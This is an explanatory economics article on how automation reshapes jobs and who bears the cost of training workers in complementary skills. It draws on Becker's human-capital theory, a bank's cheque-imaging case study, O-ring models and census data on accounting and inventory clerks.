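# Automation and investment in complementary skills: whether jobs become more specialised and how firms respond

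## Automation, complementary skills and who pays for training

Automation is the transfer of a task from a worker to a machine or a computer program. A task is a unit of work, such as reconciling a bank statement or welding a seam, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines often take over only some of the tasks in a job, so the worker keeps the same job title while the work changes. The remaining tasks may require more skill than the old job did, less skill, or different skills. If they require more, someone has to pay for the training, and employers will not necessarily do so.

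*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes production as a set of tasks that can each go to skilled workers, unskilled workers or machines. For a smartphone, these include designing it, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking quality, keeping the inventory and selling the phone. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, which distinguishes it from other technological changes. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling but takes no task away, and neither does new inventory software that replaces old inventory software. Technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, as computer-assisted design tools did. In the paper's model, new tasks for people tend to raise wages, while automation always lowers labour's share of national income and can lower the real pay of the workers it displaces. A better drill may also hurt the people who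 use it, because if customers want a limited number of holes, faster drilling means fewer hours of work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to using "augmenting technology" as a label for everything that works alongside people.

A skill is a complement to a technology if adopting the technology makes the skill more valuable, and a substitute if it makes the skill less valuable. One person can have both kinds of skill. For example, accounting software is a substitute for an accountant's quick mental arithmetic but may be a complement to knowing why a client's figures look odd. The hopeful view of automation is that the tasks left to people gain value once machines do the others. This view treats people's remaining skills as complements to the machines, but it doesn't cover how people acquire those skills.

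*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treats skill as an investment, much like a purchase of equipment. Human capital, in this sense, is anything people build into themselves at some cost that raises their future income, through schooling, training at work, medical care or information about the economy. Training at work uses the trainee's time, the teacher's time, equipment and materials that could have gone into current output. Becker remarks that demand for training would be unlimited if it cost nothing.

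### Two senses of specialisation

A job can become more specialised in two ways, which studies of automation often confuse. It can become deeper, requiring more expertise, meaning the ability to do tasks that most workers cannot do without training or experience. An example is a car mechanic who used to change tyres and exhausts and now finds faults in the high-voltage systems of electric cars. It can also become narrower, with fewer kinds of task. A cook who used to prepare whole meals and now makes only salads in a bigger kitchen has a narrower job, and may well need to know less than before.

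Jobs don't narrow indefinitely because passing work from one person to the next takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that has a sequence of tasks and decides where to divide it into jobs. Three tasks allow four designs, and *n* tasks allow 2^(*n* − 1). In the paper's three-task example, the cheapest design gives each task its own job if hand-offs are instant. Once hand-offs take time, the cheapest design gives the first two tasks to one worker and leaves the third as a separate job. AI changes several parts of this calculation at once. Where AI does the task, the worker needs only enough skill to check the outcome, and for many steps checking takes less time than doing. Quicker hand-offs favour narrower jobs. But the net result depends on the workflow, and the model gives no general forecast of whether jobs will narrow or broaden.

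The effect of automation on a job also depends on how closely its tasks are linked. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes weak bundles of tasks, where AI can take over one task and leave a narrower human job, from bundles whose tasks depend on each other enough to stay together. A booking program can take over a receptionist's diary without changing the rest of the job, but it is harder to separate a teacher's marking from the teacher's knowledge of the pupil. The paper describes direct evidence of how AI changes bundles in real projects as limited, so in late 2026 this was still mostly theory.

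A job can also become deeper and broader at once. An employer can plan in advance exactly how a worker should do a job, or leave the worker to find out along the way. Zoghi, Levenson and Gibbs modelled that choice in *Why Are Jobs Designed the Way They Are?* and predicted that multitasking, discretion and skill would go together. For example, a factory worker who used to tend one machine by a fixed routine, and now sets up, programs and repairs a whole line, needs the freedom to change things and the knowledge to change them sensibly. The worker also has to handle several connected tasks, because a fault in one often starts in another. In the published version of the study, Gibbs, Levenson and Zoghi (2010) found that these attributes do cluster within jobs, and that jobs in the same establishment tend to be similar in this respect. The number of tasks a worker does is therefore a poor guide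 to how deep the job is, and a rise in the qualifications that employers ask for is weak evidence that jobs are narrowing.

### How a firm gets a skill it lacks

A firm can train the people it has, hire people who already know the work, reassign someone from another part of the business, contract the work out, or do without.

Training and hiring are the options economists write about most. Antonioli, Chioatto and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Innovation in Italian Manufacturing Firms*, treat both as lumpy costs that a firm faces whenever it changes its products or methods, so the firm compares the cost of training with the cost of hiring and sometimes pays for both. They also point out that new hires usually need some training. Each firm combines skills in its own way, so even a recruit with an entirely general skill has to learn how the firm uses it.

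Much of that learning is missing from the statistics. *Firm Training* (Black, Skipper and Smith, 2023) uses the categories of an international survey of adult skills. Formal training leads to a qualification, informal training covers courses and workshops that do not, casual training is learning from colleagues and supervisors, and learning by doing is improvement through repetition. The same course can count as formal or informal training. If a certificate takes two courses, a worker who completes both has had formal training, while one who stops after the first has had informal training. Firms do not routinely share their training records, so nearly everything researchers know comes from surveys of workers and managers, and these surveys ask different questions.

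Reassignment is even harder to observe. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes firms that change which jobs they hire for from firms that keep the same job categories but change the tasks within them, moving people towards work that AI replaces less easily. Many studies score occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that a technology could perform. These scores help show where AI may matter, but they cannot show changes in the work people do within an occupation.

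When a firm contracts work out, the freelancer or supplier bears the cost of learning and presumably charges for it. Doing without a skill can mean turning work down, accepting lower quality, or letting the skill decline because a machine does the work most of the time. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), AI produces about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, and engineers are asked to approve it. When the code is wrong or the system is down, an engineer has to do the work unaided. Doing without is therefore a decision about training, even if the firm doesn't see it that way, because leaving more to the AI increases output now but leaves less human skill in reserve later.

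### Becker's answer

Becker argued that whether a firm will pay for training depends on whether other employers could use the skills. General training is useful to many employers. A machinist trained in the army can use those skills in a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practise at others. Firm-specific training raises output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and in the extreme case has no value elsewhere. A common example is learning how a particular organisation works. Becker also cites the training of astronauts and missile crews.

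Suppose many employers compete for workers. After general training a worker produces more, and any of those employers would pay a wage that matches the higher output. The firm that did the training has to match it too, or lose the worker, so it gets nothing back. Knowing this, it will not bear the cost. The trainee will, because the trainee collects the whole return, and the usual way to pay is to accept a low wage while learning. Becker puts the firm's position in one line:

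MP + G = W + C

MP is what the worker could have produced during the training period, and G is the present value of the later surplus of output over wages. W is the wage during training, and C is the full cost of training, including lost output. With general training, competition drives G to zero, so W = MP − C. The trainee's wage is therefore below MP by the full cost of training.

The American armed forces did not follow this rule, and their experience supports Becker's argument. They paid much of the cost of training pilots and mechanics but did not match civilian wages afterwards. They easily found recruits for the skilled jobs, but those recruits left at the end of their term. Well over 90 per cent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

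Specific training works differently because rival firms have no reason to bid for it. A firm that pays for the training loses its money if the worker quits, and a worker who pays loses theirs if the firm lays them off. Becker concluded that the two would share the cost and the return, with the firm paying somewhat more than the worker could earn elsewhere.

Most of the skills needed to use new machines are general on this definition, even when they sound narrow. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, give the example of operating a printing machine. This skill is nearly useless outside the printing industry, but many printing firms have similar machines. On Becker's reasoning, a printing firm that buys new presses will not pay to teach anyone to run them.

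### Why firms pay anyway

Yet some firms do pay for general training. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside examination, so what they learn is largely general. Acemoglu and Pischke reworked figures from a 1991 survey of what apprentices cost. Firms with 500 or more employees spent about 28,200 marks a year on each apprentice, excluding the cost of trainers who also did other work. Each apprentice's output was worth about 10,300 marks at skilled workers' wages. Even if skilled workers produce twice what they earn, which would double the value of that output, the net cost was roughly 7,500 marks. The same calculation for firms with fewer than ten employees gives a gain of more than 10,000 marks per apprentice, so the evidence that employers bear the cost is much stronger for large firms. American temporary staffing agencies are a clearer example, because they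 taught typing and computer skills to anyone willing and bore all the monetary costs, even though trainees were free to leave the next day.

Hospitals also finance training posts for physicians. Richards, Seward and Whaley (2025), in *Returns to Trainees in a Highly Regulated Labor Market*, found that productivity and revenue grew by 10 to 20 per cent after a hospital funded a residency centred on procedures, and that the hospitals that benefited netted over $2 million a year. This is consistent with Becker's argument that workers pay for their own general training, because a resident whose work earns the hospital more than the post costs may be paying through a lower salary.

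The explanation in Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, starts from the fact that changing jobs is costly and slow. Because of that, a firm can pay workers somewhat less than they produce. This alone is not enough. If a firm makes 3 a year on every worker, trained or untrained, it gains nothing by training them. The firm has a reason to pay only if training widens the gap, that is, if wages rise with skill by less than output does. Economists call such a wage structure compressed. In symbols, the firm's profit from an amount of training τ is

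(1 − q) × [f(τ) − w(τ)] − c(τ)

where f is the worker's output, w the wage, c the cost of training and q the chance that worker and firm part before the return comes in.

Suppose a course costs 10 and raises a worker's output by 6 a year for three years, ignoring interest. If pay also rises by 6, the firm recovers nothing, which is Becker's case. If pay rises by only 2, the firm keeps 4 a year and recovers 12, so it trains. But if a fifth of the remaining trained workers leave before each year's return, the firm keeps 4 on 80 per cent of them in the first year, 64 per cent in the second and about 51 per cent in the third. It then recovers about 7.8 per worker trained, which is less than the course costs, so it does not train. The firm breaks even if it loses just under 9 per cent of its trained workers each year.

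The course is still worth taking because it adds 18 to output wherever the worker goes, provided the skill is general, but part of the gain goes to future employers who had no say in the decision. If the pay rise of 2 follows the worker to a new job, the worker gains 6 over the three years, which is not enough for the worker to pay for the course alone. Together the firm and the worker stand to gain 13.8, so a pay cut of 3 during training would make both better off. But the worker may be unable to borrow to cover the period of lower pay, and may reasonably doubt the firm's promise of training, since Acemoglu and Pischke note that an employer can pay the low wage and then put the trainee on ordinary production.

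Several features of real labour markets compress wages. Searching for a job takes time, which lets the current employer keep a share of any extra output. Other employers may not know what a worker has learned or how able the worker is. Minimum wages and union agreements raise pay at the bottom, so a firm can make a low-paid worker more productive without paying them more. The value of general skills can also depend on firm-specific ones. For example, knowing a piece of software is more useful to someone who also knows what their division is trying to do. A policy that makes labour markets more competitive could therefore reduce the training that firms pay for, including the places they offer to beginners.

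The measured gap between productivity and wages fits the theory. Konings and Vanormelingen, in *The Impact of Training on Productivity and Wages*, estimated that a trained worker was 23 per cent more productive and earned 12 per cent more. Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025), in *Who Pays for Training?*, used data from more than 100 countries and found that smaller firms train less. In China and Mexico, firms that spent a larger share of revenue on labour were also less likely to train. The paper compared four ways of splitting the cost of training, and only those in which firms bear a substantial part after hiring matched these patterns. This result is inferred from a model because the split is hard to observe. Firms can still recover some of the expected cost by offering lower starting wages.

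The effect of turnover on training may be more complicated than the worked example implies. Singh and colleagues consider firms that cannot outbid each other for staff because salary bands fix their pay. These firms may instead compete by offering jobs that build skill, and if workers respond strongly enough, mobility can raise investment in general skill. This result is theoretical, and it favours workers who are already more skilled.

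### What it would mean to offset displacement

Displacement is the loss of work, employment or earnings by people whose tasks a machine takes over. Whether a rise in skill makes up for this loss depends on which people we count. The comparison should be with what would have happened without the machine.

If an occupation has 1,000 people who each earn 40,000 a year, and after automation it has 800 people in more skilled jobs at 50,000, its total pay is unchanged but 200 jobs have gone. A firm in that occupation that automated early, cut its prices and took customers from its rivals may employ more people than before, in which case a study of that firm would find no displacement because the job losses happened elsewhere.

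Individual workers may have fared differently again. Suppose 300 of the 800 are newcomers who arrived with the new skill. Then 500 of the original workers have left, and if they now earn 30,000 elsewhere, each has lost as much as each of the 500 who stayed has gained. Half of the original workers are worse off, even though average pay in the occupation has risen by a quarter.

Estimates for the United States show how much the unit of analysis matters. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its pay fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per person by 8.2 per cent. A 10 per cent gain in new tasks was associated with 8.5 per cent higher relative pay and 26 per cent more hours. On these figures, a group that lost and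 gained tasks equally would have slightly lower relative pay and substantially more hours. But the people who got the new tasks need not be the ones who lost the old ones, and relative pay excludes any gain shared by all groups.

When a worker loses a job, general skills keep their value at other employers that still use them, but firm-specific skills lose theirs. Becker noted that a worker who has paid for firm-specific training and is then laid off cannot find an equally good job elsewhere.

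## A bank that automated its cheque processing

In 1994 a bank introduced the same technology into two departments in one building, and the work in them changed in opposite ways. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, call the bank Cabot Bank and describe it as one of the 20 largest in the United States. From April 1998 they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, watched the work for about ten hours in each department, and obtained the bank's records of staffing and pay. The work had hardly changed for decades before 1994, so the technology's effects are fairly easy to see. The study covers only one bank, and its managers supplied the figures, although long-serving clerks remembered similar wages.

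### Deposit processing

The downstairs department handled the cheques that customers paid in, about 2.8 million a day by 1998. Until the mid-1990s, proof machine operators did most of this work. An operator might receive several hundred cheques from a shop, with a deposit slip. She removed the staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, typed in each amount and compared the total with the slip. If the two differed, she looked for the cause, which could be her own typing error, a mistake by the shop or a lost cheque.

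Under the new system, a camera photographs each cheque as it passes through the sorting machine, and staff can open the image on any networked computer. Software also tries to read the amount, and by 1999 it succeeded with about 57 per cent of cheques. On the equipment vendor's advice, the bank divided the rest of the operator's job into three jobs. Preparers remove staples and straighten the cheques, keyers type the amounts that the software cannot read, and image balancers trace errors when a deposit does not add up.

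| Job | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Deposit processing, 1988** | | **per million cheques** |
| Proof machine operator | $10.03 | 67 |
| **Deposit processing, 1998** | | |
| Cheque preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |
| **Exceptions processing, before** | | **per 65,000 exceptions** |
| Specialised clerks | $10.64 (junior grades only) | 650 |
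| **Exceptions processing, 1998** | | |
| Exceptions clerk | $13.50 (whole unit) | 470 |

Preparers earned about 5 per cent less than operators had, and balancers about 10 per cent more. The bank paid fast keyers a bonus because they saved it from buying more workstations, and the best earned $13.50 with the bonus included. Managers recruited former operators, who already knew how to trace errors, for the balancing jobs. The bank gave them 36 hours of classroom training, starting with computer games to practise using a mouse, and then two weeks of support from an experienced balancer. Most operators made the change.

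The department needed 53 workers per million cheques a day in 1998, down from 67 ten years earlier. It laid nobody off, because volume had grown from 1 million cheques a day to 2.8 million and total staff had risen from 67 to 148. At the old rate it would have needed about 188. But most of the growth came from buying other banks, and Autor and colleagues did not track what happened to the people who had processed those banks' cheques.

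### Exceptions processing

About 3 per cent of cheques needed individual attention and went upstairs. Some would overdraw an account, some were subject to a customer's stop order, and others were large enough to need a signature check. Different clerks handled each kind. A clerk who verified signatures found the customer's card in a file, compared the two signatures and, if they differed, filled in a form for someone more senior. A cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone with the authority to decide. One manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door". Most of the clerks were women with a high-school education, and 30 per cent left each year, which the bank could tolerate because new clerks learned the work quickly.

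Dividing the work by type of exception also caused mistakes. A customer who was short of cash might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. A single cheque could then count as an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature check, so three clerks each had to find it in a large box. None of them knew everything that had happened, so the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees.

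The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks in focus groups what irritated them, and the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account, with one person handling every exception on an account. Management accepted the plan and gave the clerks 80 hours of training, half in a classroom and half on the job.

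The bank began this reorganisation before the imaging equipment was ready, so the two effects can be separated. While the bank still used paper cheques, the reorganisation reduced the staff needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day from 650 to 530, which surprised managers. Imaging then ended the search for paper cheques, and the number fell to 470. Two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from the new job design. But managers had planned that design with imaging in mind and might not have introduced it otherwise, so some of the two-thirds is an indirect effect of the technology. High turnover again allowed the bank to shrink the department without layoffs. High-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 positions that disappeared.

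Pay is harder to compare. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same economists, reports that average pay rose 27 per cent, from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. According to the journal article, the first figure covers only the 80 per cent of workers whose jobs did not involve independent work, initiative or supervision, while the second covers the whole unit. The true rise was presumably smaller, but pay did rise, since most clerks moved up a pay grade after the training and the share of staff in the more senior category grew from 20 to 35 per cent.

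The clerks who stayed earned more, but the bank's total hourly pay for the same workload still fell by at least 8 per cent. This assumes that the senior fifth of the old staff earned at least as much as the rest, in which case the 650 workers cost at least $6,916 an hour. At the 1998 average, 470 workers cost $6,345.

The saving helps to explain why the bank was willing to train its clerks, even though competing banks valued the same skills. Becker's theory suggests that this competition should have made the bank hesitate, and managers did raise pay partly because of it. Training each clerk for 80 hours at $10.64 an hour cost about $850 in wages, or $450,000 for 530 clerks. The smaller wage bill saved at least $1.1 million a year, assuming 2,000 hours per worker. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of the trainers and the imaging equipment, but the training was still cheap enough to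 pay off quickly, even in a department that lost 30 per cent of its staff each year.

Managers found the ability to "see the whole picture" hard to teach. A clerk had to understand the sequence of steps in processing a cheque and how one exception could cause another. The bank mostly hired for this skill. Managers began asking candidates about problems they had solved at school or in earlier jobs, and required several supervisors to approve each recruit. The new hiring process favoured college graduates, whom the department had not recruited before.

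### Why the two departments diverged

Autor and colleagues suspect that proof machine operators had kept each batch of cheques from start to finish because moving paper between workers was slow. They could not confirm this because the job predated everyone they interviewed. Once workers could pass cheque images to each other instantly, the bank could have its best error-finders work only on errors and pay less for removing staples. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also concludes that quicker hand-offs favour narrower jobs.

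Imaging made it just as easy to pass work between clerks upstairs, but slow hand-offs were only part of the problem there. Processing a stop order alerts a clerk to expect a false overdraft on the same account, and a clerk who handles only overdrafts misses that warning. Downstairs, removing the staples from a deposit does not help a clerk balance it. The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower had proposed a general theory along these lines, in which managers combine complementary tasks and separate the others.

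Managers could still choose how to organise the work around the technology. Some other banks introduced imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialised, and in 2002 it was too early to tell whether competition would favour one design. Customer service also mattered more upstairs, and the vice-president there had set out to create better jobs.

The exceptions job became both broader and deeper. Clerks handled more kinds of exception and needed judgement that the old jobs had not used, although their two weeks of training was a modest investment in depth. The deposit jobs became narrower, but their depth changed in different ways. Preparers needed less skill than operators had needed, while balancers needed a little more because they had to trace errors on a computer. Keyers did only one task, but few people could do it fast enough to earn the top rate.

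### The complementarity argument

The bank study depends on a distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer has written. Adding up a deposit is routine, while working out why it does not add up is non-routine. Non-routine tasks can be easy. Almost any adult can remove staples, but the task is non-routine because engineers could not write rules for it.

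The routine-task hypothesis holds that computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in solving problems and in complex communication. The paper's model has the form

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

where Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. Routine labour and computers simply add together, so a firm will not pay more for a unit of routine work than for a computer that does the same. When computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls with their price. Firms then use more routine input, all of it from computers, and each hour of non-routine work produces more because it has more to work with. With β at 0.5, halving the price of computers halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine wage. Some workers respond by moving to non-routine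 tasks.

To test this, Autor and colleagues combined the US Labor Department's ratings of occupations with employment data for 1960 to 1998. They ranked each job against all jobs in 1960 by how much of each kind of task it involved. Between 1970 and 1998 the average job rose by 11.5 percentile points in non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing people, and by 6.8 points in non-routine analytic tasks. It fell by 8.7 points in routine cognitive tasks and by 4.3 points in routine manual ones. The shifts were small in the 1960s, were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and appeared among workers at every level of education. The ratings are crude, and fast-computerising industries may have differed in other ways, but the timing supports the hypothesis.

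*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is not about computers, but its model shows most clearly why better work on the remaining tasks should matter more. The model describes products that one mistake can ruin, and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the worker performs that task. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together, and a firm cannot make up for low quality with more people, just as a restaurant cannot replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

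If a job has five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.8, and output is the product of the five qualities, then output is about 0.33. Raising one task to 0.9 increases output to about 0.37, a gain of 0.04. If machines do the other four tasks perfectly, the same improvement raises output from 0.8 to 0.9. This gain of 0.1 is about two and a half times as large, because imperfect work on the other tasks no longer reduces it. If the machines are worse than the people they replace, the gain shrinks instead, to only 0.024 when the four machine tasks are done at 0.7.

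Kremer used the model to explain why skilled workers tend to work together and why incomes differ so much between countries. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, applied it to automation. In the complementarity argument, machines take over the routine tasks, which frees the worker's time for the rest of the job. The quality of that remaining work now limits output, so an employer gains more than before from a worker who does it well, and has more reason to hire or train one. In exceptions processing, imaging meant that clerks no longer had to search for paper. They spent more of the day resolving exceptions, and their judgement had more effect on how well the bank treated its customers.

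*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explicitly accounts for the time that automation frees. In its model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks that machines do not do, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives an example in which the quality of a task rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. Suppose a worker splits a 40-hour week equally among five tasks, and eight hours on a task give a quality of 0.8. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has ten hours for each of the other four, and their quality rises to 1. Total output, the product of the five qualities, then equals the machine's quality. A machine with a quality of only 0.5 would therefore raise output from 0.33 to 0.5, even though the worker used to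 do that task at 0.8.

That result depends heavily on whether extra time improves the worker's quality. If quality stays at 0.8 regardless of hours, the machine must do better than 0.8 for output to rise. More time for strategy may well help a lawyer serve the client better, but more time to remove staples will not improve a cheque preparer's work. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because they leave out the greater value of the remaining tasks.

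Evidence from beyond the bank also supports the argument. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) describes nineteenth-century American cotton mills, where machines gradually took over most of a weaver's tasks. The labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98 per cent, and better work by the weavers accounted for about a quarter of that fall. Each weaver tended more looms, so slowness in fixing a broken thread reduced output more, and real pay rose substantially. Bessen and colleagues also found in modern job adverts that, after investing heavily in their own software, firms asked for more skills of many kinds and offered higher pay, whether or not the job needed a degree. However, adverts record what employers want from recruits, and existing staff may not have received any training.

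### When the argument fails

Even if skill becomes more valuable in the remaining tasks, workers may not keep their jobs or receive the gain.

Employment holds steady only if demand grows enough to absorb the extra output. Each worker in Cabot's deposit department handled about 26 per cent more cheques, so volume had to rise by the same proportion to keep staffing level. It rose by 180 per cent, but mainly through acquisitions, so the increase is little evidence that cheaper processing attracts more business. In the exceptions department upstairs, the bank would have needed about 90,000 exceptions a day, up from 65,000, to keep all 650 clerks. Better handling of overdrafts does not lead customers to overdraw more often, so the number of jobs fell as the work became more skilled.

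Demand had the opposite effect in the case of cash machines. Autor, drawing on research by James Bessen, reports that the number of bank tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, while cash machines spread. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, and tellers moved into selling loans and credit cards. Deregulation also encouraged new branches, so cash machines do not account for all of the growth. Tellers still became a smaller share of the workforce, and the figures end before banking by phone had most of its effect.

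For pay to rise, the remaining tasks must also be hard to staff. Somebody had to prepare cheques before the machine could read them, but preparers earned less than anyone else in the two departments because almost anyone could do the work. Newcomers can hold down pay in better jobs too. Autor cites a study of American estate agents, which found that when house prices rose, so many people entered the occupation that average earnings did not rise. Automation can also add to the supply of workers by removing the hardest part of a job, so that more people can do it.

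In the model of teams in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), all workers' wages fall as their tasks become more complementary. The O-ring calculation measures how much a worker's skill is worth to the employer, but the employer need not pay the worker that full amount.

Finally, machines must not take over the remaining tasks soon afterwards. In 2003, Autor and colleagues' examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and deciphering scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Cabot's software could already read some handwritten amounts by 1999, and as the software improved, the bank needed fewer keyers per million cheques. Imas notes that by 2026 companies were running driverless lorries commercially on some routes. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so a task is no longer safe from automation merely because nobody can write down the rules for it.

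A firm may want to automate the last human task in a job because that task is valuable. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. In the first, the worker also does 19 other tasks, so the firm would still need the worker. In the second, it is the worker's only remaining task, so the firm would save the whole wage. A worker's pay could therefore rise as machines take over the other tasks, then disappear when they take over the last. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that the effect of automation on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker.

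Job design affects this risk. Software that reads amounts took over only part of a proof machine operator's work, but it can replace a keyer entirely. Keyers also no longer need to be near the cheques. SunTrust, another American bank, was already sending images from many of its processing sites to one group of keyers outside Atlanta.

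## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States, 1980 to 2018

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States, but the two occupations then changed in opposite directions. In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept stock lists and worked out prices. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses census data to estimate how both occupations had changed by 2018.

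| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounting clerks** | | | |
| Workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| **Inventory clerks** | | | |
| Workers | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned 9 per cent more than accounting clerks in 1980 and 32 per cent less in 2018. These figures compare typical earnings, adjusted for inflation, and the accounting clerks include bookkeepers.

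Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting clerks still solved problems and made decisions that require training, while inventory clerks mostly counted, stocked and weighed goods. As a result, the average task came to require more expertise in the accounting job and less in the inventory job.

The growth in accounting clerks' pay looks less impressive when compared with that of other workers. In the same data, average pay in the United States rose by roughly a quarter. Pay for women, who held most bookkeeping jobs, rose by about 40 per cent across all occupations, so accounting clerks' pay grew no faster than women's pay in general. It did grow faster than the pay of clerical workers as a whole, which rose by only about 16 per cent.

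If hours per worker stayed the same, accounting clerks' combined pay fell by about 5 per cent, because higher wages nearly offset the loss of half a million jobs. Inventory clerks' combined pay more than doubled, although their hourly wages fell.

### Who can do the job

In Autor and Thompson's model, every task and every worker has a level on a single scale of expertise. A worker can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. Some tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, need no expertise at all. An occupation bundles tasks from different levels, and each worker in it must do all the tasks that machines do not. The paper's example of why tasks stay bundled is the travel expense claim. Filing one takes no special skill, but a professional cannot easily hand it to someone else because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

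Let *e* be a worker's level, *φ* the level of the occupation's hardest task, and *I* the level up to which machines can do tasks. The worker can hold the job only if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

In this model, either the worker or a machine must be able to do the hardest task. As in the usual task models, automation takes work from people and makes them more productive in the rest of the job. Unlike in those models, it also removes the need for a particular kind of expertise, which may have kept other people out of the job.

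The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but the main skill of an editorial assistant. Proofreading software saves the professor time, but it means the assistant has to compete with people who could not have done the job before.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, ranked by expertise from 0 to 100, and an occupation with four tasks that take equal time and require expertise of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Only the 200 people above level 80 qualify, and all of them work in the occupation for $20 an hour. A machine then takes over one task at no cost, so each worker spends the whole day on the other three and produces a third more. Customers buy about 2 per cent more for every 1 per cent fall in price, and workers receive all the revenue.

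| | Before | Easiest task goes | Hardest task goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of remaining tasks | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Average level | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| People who qualify | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Hourly pay | $20.00 | $23.09 | $16.33 |

If automation removes the easiest task, the same 200 people sell more output at a somewhat lower price, and their pay rises. If it removes the hardest task, another 200 people can do the job. They will all join if they earn less than $16.33 elsewhere, and the extra output then lowers the price enough to cut pay, even though every worker is more productive.

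The model predicts that removing easy tasks from an occupation, or adding hard ones, raises its pay and lowers its employment relative to other occupations. Removing hard tasks or adding easy ones has the opposite effects.

In the formal model, employment in occupations that keep their hardest tasks stays constant, and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Likewise, in the example, losing the easiest task leaves 200 people in the job, because anyone who could do all four tasks can still do the other three. The model therefore does not explain why the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. Employers may have raised their standards once clerks spent the whole day on difficult work, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job is equally good at it.

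### Measuring expertise by the words in a job description

To test the predictions, Autor and Thompson inferred how much expertise each task requires from the words in official job descriptions, without using the words' meanings. Specialists invent short names for things they deal with often and other people rarely meet. An economist can say "elasticity" to another economist, but needs a whole phrase to explain the idea to a stranger. Job descriptions are for job-seekers, so their writers presumably avoid jargon where they can, and a specialist term that remains suggests a specialised task.

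A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears in only a few subjects. "Pernicious" is rare but turns up in law, medicine and journalism, so it says little about the field. The scores come from a 1995 guide for educators, which counted words in 60,000 samples of text from school and college reading. The guide's index is

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is the word's frequency, adjusted for how widely it spreads across subjects. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" scores 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times less common. Autor and Thompson subtracted the index from 100 to make higher numbers mean more expertise. They also corrected it with a list of 3,000 words that most ten-year-olds know, because words such as "mop" are rare in print without being expert. The average over a task's words gives the task's score, and the average over an occupation's tasks gives the occupation's.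 One unit is a standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between occupations in 1980.

Occupations with higher scores tended to pay more. In 2018, an occupation scoring one standard deviation higher paid about 36 per cent more, or 18 per cent more after allowing for its workers' education. This link held within 11 of 12 broad groups of occupations. The exception was managers, whose job descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

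The model concerns the hardest task in a job, while this measure is an average over all the job's tasks. In the example, losing the easiest task raises the average from 50 to 60 but leaves the hardest task at 80.

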